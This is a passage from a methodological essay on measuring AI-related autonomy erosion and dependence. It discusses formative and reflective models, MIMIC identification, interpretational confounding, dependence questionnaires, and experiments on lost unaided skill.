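A statistical model is identified if the data could determine a unique value for each of its unknowns. The causal-formative model is not identified when a researcher has measured only the causes. If the only data are on offloading (x₁) and emotional reliance (x₂), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 fit as well as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver* (Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom, 2015) contrasts this with measuring effects, which lets a researcher triangulate on the cause they share. Causes can combine in infinitely many ways to produce infinitely many latent variables, and even data on an entire population would not narrow them down to one.

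The MIMIC model solves this problem by adding effects. In a diagram of the model for autonomy erosion, a circle in the middle represents the unobserved erosion, η. Two boxes on the left represent offloading and emotional reliance, and a curved line joins them because they may be correlated. An arrow runs from each box to the circle, with weights γ₁ and γ₂. A third arrow to the circle, ζ, represents unmeasured causes, such as an employer who automates decisions.

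The two other boxes, on the right, are general measures of the erosion. One is the person's rating of how much less they run their own life than they did before using AI, and the other is a close friend's rating of the same thing. An arrow runs from the circle to each rating, with loadings λ₁ and λ₂, and each rating has its own error.

Two ratings are enough to identify this model. The researcher sets λ₁ to 1 to give η a scale, which leaves six unknowns: γ₁, γ₂, λ₂, the variance of ζ and the two error variances. The data provide seven relevant numbers, which are the four covariances between the boxes on the left and the ratings, the variances of the two ratings, and the covariance between the two ratings. With only one rating, there would be three numbers for four unknowns, and the researcher could not separate ζ from the error in the rating.

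The model has a spare degree of freedom, so it can be tested. It assumes that offloading and emotional reliance affect the two ratings only through the erosion of autonomy. If the erosion affects the friend's rating twice as much as the person's own, each of the two causes must also affect the friend's rating twice as much. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008), in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*, call this the proportionality constraint, and data that violate it count against the model.

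Finding suitable measures of a formative construct's effects can be hard. *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families* treats most items in an intensive care questionnaire as contributing to satisfaction, and finds arguably reflective indicators for only one domain, communication. People's own ratings of autonomy erosion are suspect because manipulation can leave them feeling free, and a friend may notice only some of the changes. Edwards also objects that researchers must add outcomes to identify the model, even when their theory ends with the construct.

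ζ raises a further question. Methodologists advise researchers to include a census of formative indicators, yet a model with ζ admits that some are missing. Hardin asks how to reconcile the two. For autonomy erosion, overlooking a cause such as the employer's automation would leave the construct intact, but if the definition includes manipulation and no indicator covers it, the score has a narrower meaning than its name.

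Rhemtulla and colleagues point out that if the researcher does find good general measures, removing the causes from a correctly specified model would leave the latent variable unchanged. Offloading and emotional reliance would still help to explain why someone's autonomy had eroded, but only the ratings would measure that erosion. This objection is more damaging than Edwards's objections because it applies even if the causes are real, distinct from the construct and perfectly recorded.

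### Meaning that shifts with the outcome

Many researchers have no general measures and use outcomes instead, such as exam results or loneliness. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, argue that formative constructs are then especially prone to interpretational confounding, in which estimation gives a construct a different meaning from the one the researcher assigned. The sociologist David Heise described the problem in 1972, writing that the estimated construct is "the composite that best predicts the dependent variable in the analysis". Its meaning therefore depends on that variable as much as on the indicators.

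Suppose two research groups study the same students, and each builds a measure of autonomy erosion from offloading and emotional reliance. The two indicators are standardised and uncorrelated. The first group chooses the weights that best predict marks lost in exams, which correlate 0.6 with offloading and 0.1 with emotional reliance. The second group chooses the weights that best predict loneliness, which correlates 0.1 with offloading and 0.6 with emotional reliance.

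When standardised predictors are uncorrelated, the best weights are their correlations with the outcome. The first group therefore weights offloading and emotional reliance 6 to 1, and the second 1 to 6. The table shows how well each score predicts both outcomes, with an equally weighted score for comparison.

| Weights (offloading : emotional reliance) | Correlation with marks lost | Correlation with loneliness |
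|---|---|---|
| 6 : 1 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 1 : 6 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Both groups call their score "autonomy erosion", but the two scores correlate at only (6 × 1 + 1 × 6) / (6² + 1²) = 12/37, or about 0.32. A student who is two standard deviations above average in offloading and average in emotional reliance gets 12 points from the first group and 2 from the second.

Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, attributes interpretational confounding to a mistake in the model's structure, together with a lack of identification that hides the mistake, rather than to causal indicators. He argues that it does not occur with either type of indicator when the model is correctly specified.

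The example supports him if the researchers pool their outcomes. If one construct carried all the effects of both indicators, the ratio between the indicators' correlations would be the same for marks lost as for loneliness. Instead it is 0.6/0.1 = 6 for one outcome and 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 for the other. A MIMIC model with both outcomes would fit badly, and the researchers would learn that no single construct links these indicators to both marks and loneliness.

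Howell, Breivik and Wilcox replied in *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?* (2007) that researchers typically can't detect such mistakes in practice, so different constructs keep the same name from study to study. Suppose the first group uses marks lost in mathematics and in history, and the second uses two questions about loneliness, so that each has the two outcomes that identification requires. If offloading correlates 0.6 with marks lost in both subjects and emotional reliance correlates 0.1 with both, the first model satisfies the proportionality constraint perfectly. The second satisfies it in the same way, yet the weights are still 6 to 1 in the first model and 1 to 6 in the second. For this reason, Franke and colleagues warn that two measures of the same outcome provide no test of a formative construct.

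Franke and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on 331 films. They modelled the attractiveness of a film's personnel as a formative construct, with the drawing power of its stars, director and producer as indicators. Star power had the largest weight, at 0.20, when the outcomes were the numbers of cinema screens in the first and second weeks. Only the director's power had a significant effect when the outcomes were critics' and viewers' ratings. All three mattered, and the director's power mattered most, when the outcomes were short-term and long-term box office. Each of these models fitted well, but when they combined all six outcomes with video and DVD rentals, the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, fell to 0.51.

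Rhemtulla and colleagues attribute the problem to confusing measures of a construct with things it might influence. Two good measures of eroded autonomy should correlate only because of the erosion. Outcomes such as marks and loneliness could be linked in many other ways, including through illness or family trouble. Researchers who use such outcomes to identify the model are in effect treating them as measures, and the latent variable becomes whatever the outcomes have in common.

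Bollen is right that the fault lies in the model. But to find and correct it, researchers need to measure sufficiently different outcomes, and a group studying exams has little reason to ask about loneliness. Two groups could therefore report opposite effects of "autonomy erosion" while agreeing on all the facts.

### What fixed weights solve and what they cost

Researchers can avoid interpretational confounding by fixing the weights before they look at any outcome. An equally weighted score is x₁ + x₂ whether the study concerns exams or loneliness. Rhemtulla and colleagues note that composites with fixed weights avoid the problem because their weights do not come from fitting a latent variable model.

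The equally weighted score predicts each outcome less well than a score tailored to it. In the example, each tailored score explains 37% of the variance in its own outcome, while the equally weighted score explains about 25% of each. Equal weights also give the same total to a student who offloads heavily and one who relies heavily on a chatbot for comfort, although the first risks losing marks and the second risks being lonely. Someone also has to justify the weights on grounds other than prediction, such as how much harm each indicator represents.

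Bollen and Diamantopoulos reject some critics' view that researchers should fix the weights in every formative model. In a causal-formative model, a weight is the size of an effect, so researchers should estimate it rather than choose it in advance. They can choose the weights in a composite, because those weights are decisions about what to count. Rhemtulla and colleagues add that nobody would claim that indicators "measure" the composite they form, so a developer who publishes an equally weighted index should not describe it as an estimate of a hidden level of erosion.

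### Measuring the facets first

Edwards's alternative keeps several contributors to a general construct but measures each of them reflectively. For autonomy erosion, the researcher would write three questions about offloading, three about lost skill and three about emotional reliance, with the questions in each set nearly paraphrasing one another. Each set reflects its own latent variable, or facet. The three facets cause a general erosion of autonomy, which at least two other questions measure directly.

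This design allows for error in every item and no longer treats answers as causes. If a facet has only one item, the researcher can assume that item's reliability instead of estimating it. A reliability of 0.8, for example, fixes the error at 20% of the item's variance. Edwards prefers direct measures of the general construct to outcomes such as exam results, because direct measures keep the construct's meaning more stable.

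The model is closer to what Bollen and Diamantopoulos defend than the title *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* suggests. It still has an equation in which several things cause a construct, with coefficients (γs) and a disturbance term (ζ), and it still needs reflective measures to be identified. Edwards objects mainly to treating raw scores as the causes. When the construct is nothing more than its dimensions taken together, he would drop it and study the dimensions jointly. The design makes the questionnaire longer, since three facets with three items each and two general questions make eleven items. It also doesn't suit a formative questionnaire whose developers removed every redundant item, because each facet needs redundant items.

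### Composites as designed artefacts

In *Confirmatory Composite Analysis*, Schuberth, Henseler and Dijkstra (2018) defend composites without claiming that they measure a hidden attribute. They distinguish behavioural concepts, such as a student's anxiety, from artefacts that people design for a purpose, such as a training programme for teachers. A common factor suits behavioural concepts because they exist whether or not anyone studies them. A composite suits artefacts, and the test of an artefact is whether it is useful.

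An autonomy index that a developer uses to decide which model versions need further review would be an artefact in this sense. The developer would have to show that the index picks out the versions that need review, but not that a single quantity of erosion exists.

A composite can still fail a test against data. Schuberth and colleagues let its indicators correlate in any way, but assume that the composite carries all the information linking those indicators to other variables. In their simplest illustration, two indicators form a composite related to two outside variables, which leaves one testable restriction. If the indicators are offloading and emotional reliance and the outside variables are marks lost and loneliness, this restriction is again the proportionality constraint, which the composite fails.

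Formative constructs also require at least one connection between the composite and something outside it. Without one, the data cannot determine the weights, and nobody can judge whether the composite serves its purpose. Fixing the weights in advance solves only the first problem.

### Indicators that act separately

Formative and reflective latent variable models both usually assume that the construct, rather than its indicators, affects outcomes. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, argues that this assumption is often false and that a well-fitting factor model provides no evidence for it. The indicators may correlate as a one-factor model predicts even if they, rather than the factor, affect health or happiness.

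VanderWeele's main example is an index of social integration that adds up attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends and marital status. Among 76,362 participants in the Nurses' Health Study, those in the top quarter of the index had a 21% lower rate of new coronary heart disease over 22 years than those in the bottom quarter. The researchers also examined each indicator separately. Attending services more than once a week was associated with an 18% lower rate, but they found no evidence of an association for the other three. These associations may be confounded, but if social integration protected the heart as a single quantity, all four indicators should have been related to heart disease.

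Reflective scales can fail in the same way. Four of the five items in the Satisfaction With Life Scale are associated with mortality, but the fifth, about whether people would change anything if they could live their lives again, has effectively no association with it.

VanderWeele proposes keeping such scores but interpreting them more modestly. Suppose people with an autonomy-erosion score of 6 are lonelier than people with a score of 5. Even after adjusting for all confounding, the difference in loneliness is between two imaginary groups, one given the mixture of offloading, lost skill and emotional reliance found among people who score 6, and the other given the mixture found among those who score 5. It isn't the effect of one unit of erosion. If emotional reliance accounts for the whole difference, a programme that lowers scores by reducing offloading would leave people just as lonely.

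Using the score as an outcome is easier to justify. VanderWeele accepts an average for this purpose if its users value the indicators equally. *Improper use of formative endogenous variables* (2013) still recommends analysing the causes of each indicator separately, because an effect on the total can be ambiguous. For example, a redesigned chatbot might reduce offloading by one point and raise emotional reliance by one point, leaving the total unchanged.

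### Networks

Rigdon and colleagues object to the habit of calling every non-reflective measure formative. One alternative they mention is that the indicators are directly related elements of a causal system. For example, someone who hands over her writing to a chatbot gets less practice, loses skill, finds it harder to manage without the chatbot and therefore hands over more. In this account, offloading, lost skill and dependence reinforce one another, and no further construct causes them or results from them.

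Interventions work differently in a network like this. Suppose each extra point of offloading adds 0.5 points of lost skill, each point of lost skill adds 0.8 points of dependence, and each point of dependence adds 0.5 points of offloading. A new writing assistant raises offloading by 1 point. The resulting dependence raises offloading by a further 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, then by 0.04, and so on, until the total increase is 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 points. Lost skill rises by 0.625 points and dependence by 0.5. If regular practice without AI stopped offloading from reducing skill, offloading would rise by only 1 point, and neither skill nor dependence would change.

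A network can produce the same correlations as a common factor, so telling the two apart usually takes repeated measurements or experiments. The network account also changes what a total means. Dana's score would show roughly how far the process has gone, but not which links are strongest, and what to do about it would depend on those links.

### What survives on each side

Defenders of causal-formative indicators are right that some indicators are causes. Rhemtulla and colleagues agree, and warn that fitting a reflective model to causes produces wrong estimates and fruitless arguments about a questionnaire's factors. Edwards's objections are therefore no reason to calculate alpha for Dana's three changes and drop the one about drafting.

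The causes of erosion do not measure the erosion itself. A developer with ratings of offloading and emotional reliance from a million conversations still cannot estimate how much erosion has resulted without measuring it separately. If such separate measures exist, they should supply the score, and the ratings should help explain it.

Most of the criticism doesn't apply to composites, because they involve no claim about a hidden cause or effect. The objection about mixed dimensions still applies, as does VanderWeele's point that a composite's indicators may have different effects. A composite therefore needs fixed weights and separate results for each indicator.

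Howell and colleagues advise researchers who are testing theories to use reflective measures whenever possible. This is good advice for a psychologist who wants to know whether dependence on AI makes people lonely. But a developer checking whether a new model distorts more of its users' beliefs, values or actions would miss some distortions by keeping only those that correlate with each other.

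## Measuring dependence on AI with questionnaires

Psychologists who take Howell and colleagues' advice and measure dependence reflectively can choose from many questionnaires. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that most scales take their criteria from research on behavioural addiction. Researchers have adapted items about social media, smartphones, computers and fast food. Dagnino and colleagues object that developers tend to assume that problematic AI use has the same structure as gambling or gaming instead of testing whether it does.

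### From thirty items to eleven

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Dependency* presents the Generative AI Dependency Scale, which Goh, Hartanto and Majeed built in much the usual way. They began with 30 items based on research into internet and smartphone addiction, and revised them to suit a technology that writes text and helps with decisions.

They then used exploratory factor analysis, which groups items using only their correlations. Each group suggests a factor, or possible common cause. Developers usually delete an item that loads weakly on every factor, or about equally on several. In a confirmatory factor analysis, they specify in advance which items belong to which factor and check whether the implied correlations match the data. They should do this with new respondents, because a structure nearly always fits well on the data that suggested it.

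The final questionnaire has eleven items. Three measure cognitive preoccupation, meaning an urge to use generative AI and persistent thoughts about it. Four cover negative consequences for people's performance and their confidence in their abilities, and four cover withdrawal, or discomfort when AI is unavailable. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 5. When people answered again a week later, their scores were similar, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87.

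*Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026) tested a Turkish translation of the scale on 640 people. The three-factor model fitted well, and every loading was above 0.6. Cronbach's alpha was 0.78 for preoccupation, 0.79 for negative consequences, 0.92 for withdrawal and 0.91 for all eleven items together. Alpha for the whole scale is high largely because the scale has so many items. By the formula for alpha, the average correlation between items is about 0.48 for the whole scale and about 0.74 for the four withdrawal items. Alkan and colleagues suggest that the withdrawal items correlate so strongly because they describe one narrow experience, distress at losing access.

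Developers also check that a scale works the same way in different groups, which is called measurement invariance. They fit the model to all the groups at once and require more of its parts to be equal across groups at each step, starting with the assignment of items to factors, then the loadings, then the expected answer to each item at a given level of the factor, and finally the error variances. If the fit barely worsens, a difference in scores between groups is less likely to come from the groups reading the items differently. The Turkish version passed every step for eight groupings, including age, education and whether people used AI.

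It is strange that the scale passed the comparison between users and non-users, because people who don't use AI have nothing to withdraw from. If their answers correlate in the same way as users' answers, the items may partly measure attitudes to AI or a habit of agreeing with statements. All eleven items are worded in the same direction, so someone who agrees with everything gets a high dependence score. But only 48 participants were non-users, too few to conclude much either way.

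### What the cuts removed

Alkan and colleagues also report why the original scale lacks two dimensions that are standard in addiction research, tolerance and mood regulation.

Goh and colleagues left out tolerance, the need for more of something to get the same effect, because growing use of AI may only show that someone has become more efficient with it. They made this choice on conceptual grounds, and it was sensible for frequency of use. Zhang and colleagues' GAI Dependence Scale instead includes a dimension for intensity of use. Respondents raise their dependence score by agreeing that "I intend to increase my usage of GAI to enhance performance", although an ambitious employee who doesn't depend on AI might well agree.

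But tolerance means needing more help to get the same result, which is different from simply using AI more. Suppose Dana once had the chatbot check her messages for typos, and now needs three rounds of its revisions before she dares to send the same kind of message. Efficiency doesn't explain that change. Better items could have measured it, but dropping the whole dimension left it unmeasured.

Mood regulation, meaning the use of AI to feel better, was dropped because it overlapped too much with negative consequences. The stated reason is again about meaning, but it is less convincing. A widower who talks to a chatbot every night until he can sleep, and works normally the next day, regulates his mood without harming his performance. A very high correlation between respondents' answers on the two dimensions would have been a statistical reason to merge them, but it wouldn't show that they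 mean the same thing.

If the construct is reflective, the two cuts may do little damage, because the widower's dependence should still appear in his answers about withdrawal. In a formative construct, those answers can't make up for what was cut. A composite without mood regulation leaves out his nightly conversations, and a causal-formative model moves their influence into ζ, the error term for omitted causes.

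Statistics played a larger part in choosing the items for LLM-D12, a scale of dependence on large language models. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) wrote 26 items on four themes: personal relevance, one-sided bonds with the AI, productivity, and reliance on AI for decisions. They checked whether people who were more dependent overall chose higher answers on each item, and removed seven items that failed. They also removed items with factor loadings below 0.50. The final scale has 12 items on two factors.

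Yankouskaya and colleagues' first analysis of the items suggested three factors, so the number of dimensions depended partly on which items they kept. They confirmed the final structure on half of their 526 participants, but they had used the whole sample when first selecting items, which makes the confirmation less independent than it looks.

A rule based on loadings can also remove the most serious signs of dependence, because few people report them. Suppose half of respondents say they feel uneasy without a chatbot, and 2% say they have stopped taking a medicine on its advice. Even if everyone in the 2% is also uneasy, the ordinary correlation between the two answers can't exceed √(0.02/0.98), or about 0.14. Analysts can largely avoid this ceiling by using correlations designed for yes-or-no or ordered answers. Otherwise they may mistake the medicine item's rarity for a sign that it measures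 dependence poorly, and discard it.

### What a second-order factor can show

Goh and colleagues report support for a second-order factor, a general dependence that causes preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal, which in turn cause people's answers to the items. Alkan and colleagues also report support for this structure, and take it as a reason to add up the scores on all eleven items.

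The evidence is much weaker than it seems, because a second-order factor over three dimensions can fit perfectly for the same reason as a one-factor model of three items. For example, if preoccupation correlates 0.60 with negative consequences and 0.48 with withdrawal, and negative consequences and withdrawal correlate 0.40, second-order loadings of about 0.85, 0.71 and 0.57 reproduce these correlations exactly. If the correlations were 0.30, 0.60 and 0.20, loadings of about 0.95, 0.32 and 0.63 would also reproduce them exactly.

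In the Turkish study, the model with three correlated factors and the model with a second-order factor both have 41 degrees of freedom. They are two ways of writing the same model, so they should fit identically unless the second-order version needs an impossible loading. The small difference between the reported chi-squares, 112.4 and 120.1, presumably comes from the estimation. Good fit is evidence for the three groups of items, but it can't show that one general condition underlies them.

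A fourth dimension would have let the developers test whether their total score measures one thing, but they dropped tolerance and mood regulation.

The total may instead be a composite of the three dimensions, each measured by a reflective subscale. Adding them is then a decision about what to count, which a researcher would have to defend.

### Questionnaires that disagree about the number of dimensions

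Other developers have found anything from one dimension to five.

| Scale | Source of the items | Items kept | Participants | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence scale | Emotional dependence only | 5 | 5,855 | 1 |
| LLM-D12 | Theory of why people come to depend on language models | 12 | 526 | 2 |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | Internet and smartphone addiction | 11 | 1,333 over six studies | 3, with a second-order factor |
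| GenAI Reliance Types Scale | Theories of metacognition, AI literacy and learning | 20 | 382 | 5 |

In *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) set out to isolate emotional dependence from task use and time spent, so a single factor was the expected result. That result shows that emotional dependence is coherent as a construct, but not that emotional dependence and reliance at work form a single condition.

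LLM-D12 is evidence that instrumental and relationship dependence on AI are separate. Its instrumental factor covers reliance on the AI for decisions and mental work, and its relationship factor covers treating the AI as a companion. Among the original items, one about improving people's work averaged 4.58 on a six-point scale, while one about adding to their social life averaged 2.01. Two people could get the same total score, one by relying on AI for mental work and the other by treating it as a companion.

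*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) treats reliance as a set of habits rather than an amount. A strategic user plans how to use the AI and evaluates its output; an instrumental user delegates surface tasks; a dependent user also hands over ideas and arguments; and a dialogic user develops a text in conversation with the AI. Hossain and Nawmi specified these types in advance and compared six models. The best model had five factors because it split strategic reliance into deliberate use and critical evaluation. Its fit was acceptable but not excellent (a comparative fit index of 0.92).

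Adding up those twenty items would be a mistake, because checking the AI's claims carefully and submitting its essays unread would both raise the total. Hossain and Nawmi also separate dependent reliance, which is something students do, from dependence as a psychological disposition, since a student can outsource every essay without any emotional attachment to the tool. Wu, Ni and colleagues measure a disposition in *Development and Validation of the AI Dependence Scale for Chinese Undergraduates*, and divide it into emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, and loss of control.

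Part of the disagreement comes from the item pools, since factor analysis can't find a dimension that nobody wrote items for. Names are also a poor guide to what the items measure, so researchers have to read the items to compare results across studies. Dagnino and colleagues describe a scale whose "functional dependence" factor mostly measures trust in the AI's output, and another that mixes loss of control with statements such as "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend".

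Dependence on AI seems to include at least two kinds, instrumental and emotional, and a reflective model is more plausible for each kind separately than for both together.

### Whether withdrawal and harm are symptoms

Withdrawal passes most of the tests for a reflective indicator. If Dana became less dependent on her chatbot, an outage would presumably bother her less, and the four withdrawal items are so close in meaning that dropping one would barely change what they measure. But a backup chatbot would also reduce her unease while leaving her as dependent on AI as before. Low withdrawal in people who never lose access is therefore weak evidence of independence.

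Negative consequences are harder to classify. Alkan and colleagues define dependency as a perceived difficulty in functioning, thinking or completing tasks without generative AI. Under that definition, poor performance can result from dependence, but circumstances also affect it. Two students may be equally unable to write an essay without AI, but if one has handwritten exams and the other submits coursework from home, only the first is likely to report that AI has damaged her results. If the second student's university brought back handwritten exams, his questionnaire score could rise even though his dependence hadn't changed.

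Alkan and colleagues also say that preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal characterise this stronger form of reliance. If harm is part of what dependence means, someone who can't work without AI but suffers no harm is by definition less dependent than an equally reliant person who is harmed, and the questionnaire's harm items are components of a composite. Developers can instead define harm as an effect of dependence, and a reflective model suits only that definition.

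The choice matters when researchers study what dependence does to people. Goh and colleagues found that higher scorers procrastinated more and had lower task performance, weaker critical thinking and greater loneliness. The items on negative consequences already cover performance, so this overlap may explain part of the association with performance. Suppose the three subscales (preoccupation, withdrawal and negative consequences) correlate 0.5 with one another, and only negative consequences correlates with poor performance, at 0.4. An equally weighted total of the standardised subscales will then correlate 0.4/√6, or about 0.16, with poor performance. Overlap is less likely to explain the association with loneliness.

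*Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students* (Li, Zhang and Yang, 2026) used the full scale with 982 students in China. Students with higher dependency scores felt they had learned slightly less (−0.087 in standardised terms), but this association was no longer significant after adjustment for how often they used AI. Higher scorers also persisted less with difficult work, which was linked to lower perceived learning. To separate dependence from its effects, researchers could measure it by preoccupation and withdrawal only and treat harm as an outcome.

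### The precedent of substance use disorder

Addiction researchers have faced the same problem for longer and have far more data. A DSM-5 diagnosis of substance use disorder requires at least two of eleven criteria, which include tolerance, withdrawal, craving, failed attempts to quit and neglect of obligations. There are 2,036 ways to meet two or more, and two people with mild cases may have no criterion in common. Yet analysts repeatedly report that the criteria fit a single factor. Partly because of this evidence, the manual's revisers merged the separate DSM-IV diagnoses of abuse and dependence.

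In *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, Robert MacCoun finds it suspicious that a single factor fits the diagnostic criteria. Experts spend years arguing over which criteria to include. They would have little to argue about if the criteria were interchangeable signs of one disorder, and a single factor is surprising if the criteria are distinct. This argument is a little too simple, because a fever and a cough are distinct but can have one cause, and doctors might reasonably debate which of them to put on a checklist. But MacCoun is right that a good fit doesn't establish a common cause, and he describes several other ways to interpret the checklist.

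On a formative reading, the criteria make up the disorder because a committee chose them. Simulation studies found that fitting a reflective model to data with a formative structure can produce misleading fit estimates, but nobody had shown that this explained the DSM results.

Distinct criteria could also form one dimension if they were stages, so that anyone who meets a late one has already met the earlier ones. This model, which psychologists call a Guttman scale, fits the evidence poorly. Stages should appear in a consistent order, but when MacCoun compared two studies on four criteria they shared, the average correlation between the studies' orderings was −0.20.

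MacCoun prefers a causal or network account, in which the criteria affect one another. Tolerance leads people to seek larger doses, and the extra time spent obtaining them crowds out other activities. The most telling evidence comes from European trials that gave registered heroin users easy access to high-quality heroin. The users committed fewer crimes, became healthier and were more likely to hold a job, yet many substantially increased their daily dose. If one underlying disorder drove all the criteria, they should have improved or worsened together.

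An employer could run a similar trial by giving some staff reliable, unlimited access to an AI system. Their unease about losing access might fall while they handed the system more of their work. On a one-factor scale, these two changes could cancel out in the total score.

### Whether the items make attachment look like illness

In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues took items from well-known scales of social media addiction and replaced "social media" with "spending time with friends". They gave the questionnaire to 807 people and validated it with the same methods other developers had used for their scales. They found three factors: social rumination, life disruption and affective reactions. Scores were stable over four weeks, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.86, and they related plausibly to personality and risk-taking. In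 the sample, 69% of people met a standard criterion from the literature for addiction, in this case to spending time with friends.

The study was satire with a serious purpose. It had a precedent, since the term "Internet Addiction Disorder" reportedly began in 1995 as a psychiatrist's joke (The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society). If a scale for addiction to friends can pass the usual checks, passing them is poor evidence that heavy users of AI are ill. People may think about a chatbot often and miss it because they enjoy its company or find it useful. *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency* (Liu and Liu, 2026) found that, among 1,869 students in China, those who considered AI more useful for learning also had higher dependency scores (a standardised association of 0.303). Usefulness may lead to dependence,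 or some of the items may measure appreciation instead.

The figure of 69% depends heavily on the rule for counting someone as addicted. Respondents qualified if they answered "neither agree nor disagree" or higher on more than half of the items, so anyone who chose the middle option throughout would count as addicted. The Generative AI Dependency Scale has no cut-off, so it can be used to rank people but not to diagnose them. Alkan and colleagues leave it to future research to establish a cut-off.

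Another reply is that dependence can be worth measuring even if it isn't an illness. Yankouskaya and colleagues avoid clinical criteria for this reason, and say that dependency on a language model doesn't necessarily indicate dysfunction. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses* distinguishes addiction, which has clinical symptoms such as craving, from dependence, in which people voluntarily give up thinking for themselves and their abilities decline. Most friendships don't involve this kind of dependence.

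Items about harm also help. Satchell and colleagues' participants averaged 3.34 out of 5 on social rumination but only 2.37 on life disruption, so a rule requiring disruption would probably have classified far fewer of them as addicts. Without its items on negative consequences, the Generative AI Dependency Scale would be a cleaner reflective measure, but it would be worse at distinguishing harmful dependence from fondness for a useful tool. Developers can keep both advantages by reporting harm as a separate score.

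Even a separate harm score would record only what people believe AI has done to them. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three studies in which people rated their own AI literacy and also took a test of it. The correlation between ratings and test scores was 0.055 (95% CI −0.047 to 0.156). AI literacy is a different construct from dependence, but people who misjudge how well they understand AI may also misjudge which skills they have lost.

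## Measuring offloading and the loss of unaided skill

A test can measure people's skills even when they misjudge which ones they have lost. Researchers can record how much work a person hands to an AI system, how well the person does with it, and how well they do without it afterwards. Studies often merge these three quantities, but someone can hand over a lot of work without losing any skill, or do excellent work with AI that they could never have done alone. To find out whether a skill has eroded, researchers have to measure unaided performance and compare it with that of similar people who did not use the AI.

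### The loss calculation

Suppose Dana scores 60 out of 100 on a test of writing difficult messages, and 80 when her chatbot helps. A year later she takes an equally hard test without the chatbot and scores 50, though she still scores 80 with it. By then, a comparison group that also began at 60 but wrote without AI has improved to 65.

| Comparison | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from assistance | 80 − 60 | 20 |
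| Drop when the chatbot is unavailable | 80 − 50 | 30 |
| Raw loss of unaided skill | 60 − 50 | 10 |
| Loss against the comparison group | (60 − 50) + (65 − 60) | 15 |

The 30-point drop is the largest figure, but it is a poor measure of what happened to Dana, because 20 of those points are help the chatbot gave her from the start. She would lose them without the chatbot even if her own writing had not changed. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls this kind of contrast the tool-removal cost. Trattner warns that, despite its name, it measures what the tool contributes at the moment, not lost skill or psychological dependence.

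Dana's 15-point loss combines a 10-point decline in her writing with the 5 points she would have gained from practice. If she had instead risen from 60 to 62, she would have fallen 3 points behind the comparison group without getting worse. That is still erosion if the baseline is what would otherwise have happened, but it isn't deskilling in the ordinary sense.

The figure of 15 is a guess for Dana alone, since she might have fallen behind the group for some other reason. An average from a randomised trial is better supported.

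Researchers also have to decide what the comparison group does. Trattner imagines people who practise judging whether claims are true. On a later test without AI, they average 70% if they practised with AI, 70% if they practised alone, and 60% if they did something unrelated. Practising with AI therefore makes no difference to scores compared with practising alone, but raises them by 10 points compared with not practising. Students who would otherwise have done the work unaided should be compared with people who practised alone, while people who would never have checked the claims should be compared with those who didn't practise.

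### Experiments that found a loss

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students. According to PsyPost, it took place over four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023. One group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, with instructions meant to protect learning, and a third had no AI.

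During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than students who had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss. A metric that treated a large assisted gain as a sign of dependence would therefore have wrongly ranked GPT Tutor as the more harmful tool. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, so a questionnaire might have missed the loss.

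Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant for two tasks, which they had up to 35 minutes to complete, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026), and the AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, possibly because programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

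This gap of 17 percentage points and the 17% loss in the mathematics trial are on different scales. In relative terms, 50% is about 25% lower than 67%. The two results also measure different things, because no participant in the programming experiment knew Trio beforehand, so the AI group learned less of a new skill rather than losing one they had.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants in total. The researchers gave some participants an assistant based on GPT-5 to help with fractions or reading comprehension, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three fraction problems, compared with 74% in the comparison group.

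Much of that gap may have come from the rule for excluding participants. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with an unaided pretest, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% for the AI group against 77% for the comparison group), though it was still statistically significant. In the reading experiment, the corresponding figures were 76% and 89%.

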